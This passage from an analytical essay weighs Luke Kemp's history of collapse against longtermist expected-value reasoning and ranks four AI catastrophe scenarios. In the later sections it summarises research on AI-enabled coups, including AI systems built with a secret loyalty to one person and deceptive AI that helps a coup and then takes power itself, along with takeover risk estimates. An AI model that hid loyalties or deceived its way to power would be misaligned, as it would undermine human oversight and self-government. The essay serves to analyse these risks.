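Longtermists also count the value of the long-term future, which is a much larger term. Suppose the future after these 100 people is worth 1,000,000 if humanity keeps or regains its technical abilities, and nothing if it never recovers. A 1 per cent chance of no recovery then lowers the expected value by 10,000. Suppose also that in the other 99 per cent of cases, the collapse leads to a fairer society and makes the whole future 1 per cent better. That raises the expected value by 10,000 × 0.99, or 9,900.

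| | Change in expected welfare |
|---|---|
| 20 deaths, with survivors rising from 10 to 12 | −40 |
| 1 per cent chance of no recovery | −10,000 |
| Future 1 per cent better in the other 99 per cent of cases | +9,900 |
| Total | −140 |

The result is a small loss, but it depends entirely on two guesses. The collapse would be a large net gain if the future were 2 per cent better instead of 1 per cent, and a large net loss if the chance of no recovery were 2 per cent. In general, if the probability of never recovering is p, the future has to improve by p / (1 − p) for the collapse to break even, ignoring the small first row.

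Kemp's cases are mostly relevant to that first row. They give some idea of how many people died in past collapses and how the survivors lived, though the evidence from bones and migration is uncertain. The first row is by far the smallest figure in a longtermist's calculation.

Past collapses provide very little evidence about the chance that humanity would never recover from a global collapse, because nobody has ever observed one. Some societies failed to recover. Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people near the Mississippi, lost half its population within fifty years, and nobody built another city like it in the region before Europeans came. But its people could move to other communities that still knew how to farm and hunt, so Cahokia's collapse can't show whether people could rebuild industry if every industrial country failed together.

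The improvement to the long-run future is the only large figure that Kemp's history might bear on. He argues that collapse levelled wealth and loosened the hold of rulers, but in most of his cases these changes didn't last. A pharaoh ruled all of Egypt again after about a century, and new empires rose where the Bronze Age ones had fallen. Rome is the best counterexample, since Kemp suggests that Europe's nation-states could not have emerged if the western empire had survived. However, those states took many centuries to emerge, and they went on to build colonial empires. The record gives no good reason to put the improvement at 1 per cent or any other figure, and Jehn's warning about a new Goliath is a reason to think the change could be for the worse.

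### What would be lost without recovery

In the example, a future without recovery has a value of zero. Kemp had attacked that assumption four years before the book, and much of his disagreement with the field stems from it.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp criticised the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk. This approach combines longtermism, total utilitarianism (which adds up everyone's welfare) and transhumanism (the hope that technology will carry people beyond their biological limits). They argued that these moral views had become mixed into the analysis of risks, and that some of the resulting advice might, in other people's eyes, increase the danger. For anyone who values virtue, freedom or equality, they wrote, "it is unclear why a long-term future without industrialisation is abhorrent".

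If a future that never regains industry is worth half as much as one that does, a 1 per cent chance of it means an expected loss of 5,000 instead of 10,000, and the example shows a net gain of 4,860. With the other numbers unchanged, the gains from collapse equal the losses once the non-industrial future is worth just 1.4 per cent of the industrial one.

A longtermist could answer that even 1.4 per cent may be too high. Before industrialization, the world never supported many more than a billion people, and people without advanced technology could not leave the Earth or deflect an asteroid. If each life counts equally, a future with far fewer lives is worth far less. Cremer and Kemp would presumably reply that this way of counting is one of the values they were questioning.

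A commenter on the paper's announcement also objected that a future without industry might mean losing 48.6 per cent of all infants and children, and called that "abhorrent". Kemp later told The Great Simplification that he would rather be born at random into the Palaeolithic than into the modern world, where he would probably be a poor farmer or factory worker. He found it harder to choose between being a Palaeolithic forager and being a Danish citizen. But a person born at random into the Palaeolithic would have had a high chance of dying in childhood, and a preference for the life of an adult forager doesn't account for that.

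Other critics of *Democratising Risk* complained that it tried to cover too much and often asserted its case instead of arguing for it. One thought it unfairly dismissed the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and ignored how hard it is to give future generations a vote.

Much of the early argument was about whether Cremer and Kemp had been free to publish. Cremer wrote that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that some senior scholars had tried to stop it because they feared offending funders. MacAskill replied that he was sorry to hear this and would be glad to fund serious criticism of longtermism. Several grantmakers in the field said such a paper would not count against its authors. These replies were generous but concerned the treatment of critics. MacAskill said he had only skimmed the paper, and he did not address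 its argument about industry.

Cremer and Kemp also wanted more people to have a say in which risks the world runs. Kemp still does, and he proposes handing large decisions to randomly chosen citizens, although Shanal Otchere, who reviewed *Goliath's Curse* for the website Resilience in August 2026, complained that the book offers no way forward. Kemp doubts that a jury of nurses, plumbers and farmers would have approved the first atomic test in 1945, when scientists could not fully rule out that it would set fire to the atmosphere. Such a jury might be more careful than a government with a gamble that could kill the jurors themselves. It is harder to predict how much jurors would value people who won't be born for a thousand years, and nearly all the welfare in the example above belongs to those people.

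## What the argument implies for ranking AI scenarios

Kemp would put decisions about AI before citizens' juries too. In April 2026 he told students that existential decisions about technology should not be left to private companies, and that juries should have a say in them after hearing from experts, according to Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse*. He argued that without stronger checks, AI is more likely to accelerate problems than to solve them.

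Kemp covers AI in "Endgame", the last part of *Goliath's Curse*, along with nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The show notes to El Podcast's *From Rome to Right Now* quote him calling AI "an accelerant" of arms races, surveillance and extractive economics. On this view, AI can do great harm without turning on its makers, because it strengthens existing rivalries and hierarchies.

### The Silicon Goliath

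Kemp told The Great Simplification that he sees three possible futures. He thinks the most likely is "self-termination", a global collapse that people bring on themselves, since states that keep racing to build better weapons will probably end up using them. The next most likely is the Silicon Goliath, in which algorithmic systems and mass surveillance crush democracy and freedom. The least likely is the one he wants people to fight for, in which they replace today's hierarchies with democratic institutions.

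Kemp's Silicon Goliath can arise only if people cut carbon emissions, avoid nuclear war and learn to align dangerous AI systems, which means getting them to pursue the goals their makers intend. Living standards may even rise. But all three of his Goliath fuels take a new form. Surveillance keeps people in place as rivers and walls once did, killer robots give a small group the kind of advantage that bronze swords gave, and rulers can loot data as well as grain. The head of Google or of a modern state can find out a person's income, politics and sexual tastes, far more than the first pharaohs knew about their subjects.

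Kemp considers mass surveillance states "close to the default condition" from now on. He points out that 5.7 billion people live under autocracies, and that about 45 countries are becoming more autocratic while only 18 are becoming more democratic. These figures show a worrying trend, but they don't show that AI caused it or will make it permanent.

The comparison between data and grain is loose. A farmer goes hungry when a tax collector takes his grain, but when a company copies a person's data, she still has it, and the harm comes later, if somebody uses it to control her. Data also comes from living people, so a ruler who depended on it would still need his subjects for something, as early kings needed farmers.

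Kemp blames a few companies and states for the danger. He objects that AI companies' leaders say their products could cause human extinction and build them anyway, and Wismayer adds that they lobby against regulation. Kemp says he would never work for OpenAI or any other "agent of doom", and urges others not to work for big technology companies. By contrast, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined OpenAI's nonprofit arm to reduce the risks, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

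Kemp and Christiano also disagree about how much competition constrains companies. Kemp thinks many arms races are partly rackets. His example is the Israeli company NSO Group, which, he says, sold its phone-hacking tool Pegasus to Israel's enemies with official approval. Christiano takes the race with China more seriously. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he argued that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligent system, and American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. The Pegasus sales show that security firms sometimes put profit before rivalry, but that doesn't resolve Christiano's concern about theft.

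Besides juries, Kemp proposes a $10 million limit on personal wealth, charges on companies for the damage they do, and less military secrecy. He also suggests data unions, which would bargain with technology companies over the price of their members' data. The wealth limit would probably do little about AI, because a president or chief executive with less than $10 million could still give orders to a powerful system. Juries and open military decisions would address that power more directly.

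### Four scenarios

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent AI, that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. This distinction concerns how a catastrophe arrives, while Kemp's history is more useful for asking how people would live afterwards.

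An AI-enabled failure of infrastructure would look most like the collapses Kemp studies. Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 and few people trust what they see or read. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. This is a thought experiment, but a failure that crosses sectors is plausible. AI-assisted attacks could spread between finance, energy and telecommunications because these sectors share digital foundations, according to a passage that appears to come from a 2026 article by IMF staff and is reproduced by DebateUS, a website for debaters. If several states fell but most people survived, the breakdown would be accumulative in its causes, but it would not be existential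 as long as people later recovered. It would also disable much of the surveillance that keeps rulers in power.

A small group could instead use AI to take over a state that still works. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could replace them with systems loyal to one person. A company's chief executive might also have its AI systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on until it reached the army's robots. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a plotter might need to control only part of the military. Afterwards, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies and perhaps stay in power indefinitely. Forethought is describing AI far more capable than the systems of early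 2025, and thinks countermeasures could make the risk very low. Such a coup would be as abrupt as a decisive catastrophe, but people would carry it out. Of these scenarios, it is the closest to Kemp's Silicon Goliath.

People could also lose power without anybody seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income and their influence as consumers, and a state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. In the milder version, people stay rich but no longer decide much. In the worse one, they can't compete with machines for land and energy, and may die out. *Dimensional Characterization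 and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford basic needs. The process is accumulative, except that institutions need not collapse at the end of it and may go on working very well without serving people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress, which a long enough failure of the power grid would prevent.

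The last scenario is a loss of control that ends in extinction, the standard example of a decisive catastrophe. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he put the chance of a takeover in the next year at about one in ten. He also told Patel that, unless progress slows, there is a one in three chance of an AI that could overthrow the government within a year. Neither figure is an estimate of extinction, since people might survive a takeover. Semafor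 reported that in September Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, called a 10 per cent risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate". These are informed judgements, but there are no past takeovers to check them against.

The table puts four questions to each scenario. The answers are inferences from these sources and from Kemp's history.

| | How many die? | Is domination weaker or stronger? | Can survivors live without the failed system? | Can people reverse it? |
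|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure failure | Possibly very many, but a minority | Weaker, until new rulers appear | Many farmers could; most city people couldn't for long | Probably |
| AI-enabled coup | Perhaps few at first, with atrocities possible later | Much stronger | The system keeps running, and people still depend on it | Perhaps not |
| Gradual disempowerment | Few at first, possibly everyone | Stronger, perhaps with no human in charge | Less and less, as machines take land and energy | Not after a certain point |
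| Extinction | Everyone | Nobody is left to dominate | There are no survivors | No |

Gradual disempowerment does badly on the third question partly because the obvious remedy, a government income paid to everyone out of AI profits, would make people more dependent on a state that needs them less. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would give the state economic leverage over its citizens. People would then have less power to change their government. By the Somalia–Denmark rule, their dependence would also make the state's eventual fall more harmful.

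### Where Kemp and longtermists would differ

Kemp has said which futures he finds likely, but he has not ranked these four by how bad they are. His argument suggests that extinction would be the worst, followed by gradual disempowerment, a lasting AI-enabled coup and a failure of infrastructure. Extinction is the worst because it leaves no survivors to benefit. Gradual disempowerment is worse than a coup because it may end in mass death as well as domination, although a coup could be worse if the dictator were cruel enough.

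A longtermist would probably rank the scenarios in much the same order. Extinction and a permanent dictatorship are both existential catastrophes, even if the dictatorship kills nobody. Longtermists call such an irreversible state lock-in. A breakdown from which people recover would rank far lower, however many it killed.

Kemp and longtermists are more likely to disagree about outcomes that don't last. Suppose one scenario is an infrastructure failure that kills a billion people before the world recovers, and the other is a surveillance state that feeds everyone but rules for 326 years, the average lifespan of the past states Kemp counted. Both are brief compared with a future of millions of years, so a longtermist would mainly ask which was more likely to become permanent.

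Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the breakdown has a 1 per cent chance of ending in no recovery, and so reduces the future's expected value by 1 per cent. If the surveillance state has a 10 per cent chance of lasting for ever, and would halve the future's value if it did, it reduces expected value by 5 per cent (0.10 × 0.5) and is the worse of the two. If its chance of lasting for ever is only 1 per cent, the reduction is 0.5 per cent and the breakdown is worse. The billion deaths and the three centuries of dictatorship hardly affect either result.

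Kemp would surely give them more weight, but his argument doesn't settle whether the breakdown or the surveillance state is worse. His ancient cases favour the breakdown because it would free people from a Goliath, but he also warns that very few people could now live without one. A Dane who needs dialysis would be better off under the surveillance state, while a prisoner in one of its labour camps might be better off if it fell. Any overall ranking depends on how many people are in each position, and on how much freedom a person should give up to stay alive.

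A longtermist might also accept a temporary surveillance state if it made extinction less likely, for instance by catching people building biological weapons. Kemp wants to find ways through future catastrophes that don't rely on mass surveillance or more control over society. He has reason to worry that temporary powers would become permanent, since only the people using them could end them.

### Would a Silicon Goliath fall too?

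Much of this comparison depends on whether lock-in is possible, and Kemp's theory gives some reason to doubt it. He argues that Goliaths tend to fall because their elites take too much, fight one another and make poor decisions. He accepts that the world could become a Silicon Goliath in the short term and still collapse in the long term.

But advanced AI could remove several of those weaknesses. A ruler who didn't need allies would have fewer powerful rivals within the regime. Strikes would achieve little if machines did the work, and surveillance could expose a rebellion before it began. Forethought suggests that a coup in the country leading AI development could give its leaders effective control over the rest of the world, which would leave no foreign enemy to bring them down. The ruler could still make disastrous mistakes, or the AI he trusted might have its own goals. Forethought warns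 that deceptive AI systems might help with a coup and then take power themselves, which would end the dictatorship but leave no human in control.

### What premodern cases can show about AI

A critic could say that Kemp's cases are misleading as well as outdated, because they encourage people to expect limits on power that AI may remove. The survivor effect, for instance, works only while landowners need workers. If machines could plough and fight, a smaller population would have no extra bargaining power. A collapse that spared the machines and their owners might therefore leave survivors weaker than before. The ancient record also contains nothing like an AI system that pursues its own goals.

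Kasirzadeh answers a related objection, that past collapses never ended humanity, much as Kemp does, by pointing to the modern world's connections. She cites COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent, since economies recovered.

A better defence of the old cases is that they help identify what has kept rulers in check, even if they can't predict what AI will do. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, write that past systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, because they still relied on people. Forethought's argument about coups also depends on the claim that rulers have always needed supporters. Anyone who dismisses premodern history as irrelevant therefore loses some of the best evidence that AI would change anything. Researchers can use that evidence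 to ask whether people under any government that adopts AI can still leave, stop work or refuse an order.

Oil states offer a partial modern test. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments with large oil revenues depend less on taxes and can be less responsive to their citizens. Libya's government had large oil revenues but still fell in 2011, partly because foreign forces helped defeat it. It had also needed Libyans to fight for it, whereas a government with an army of loyal machines might not need its citizens to fight. We can't tell from Libya or Rome how likely an AI system is to turn against the people who built it. To estimate that, researchers have to study how companies train such systems.
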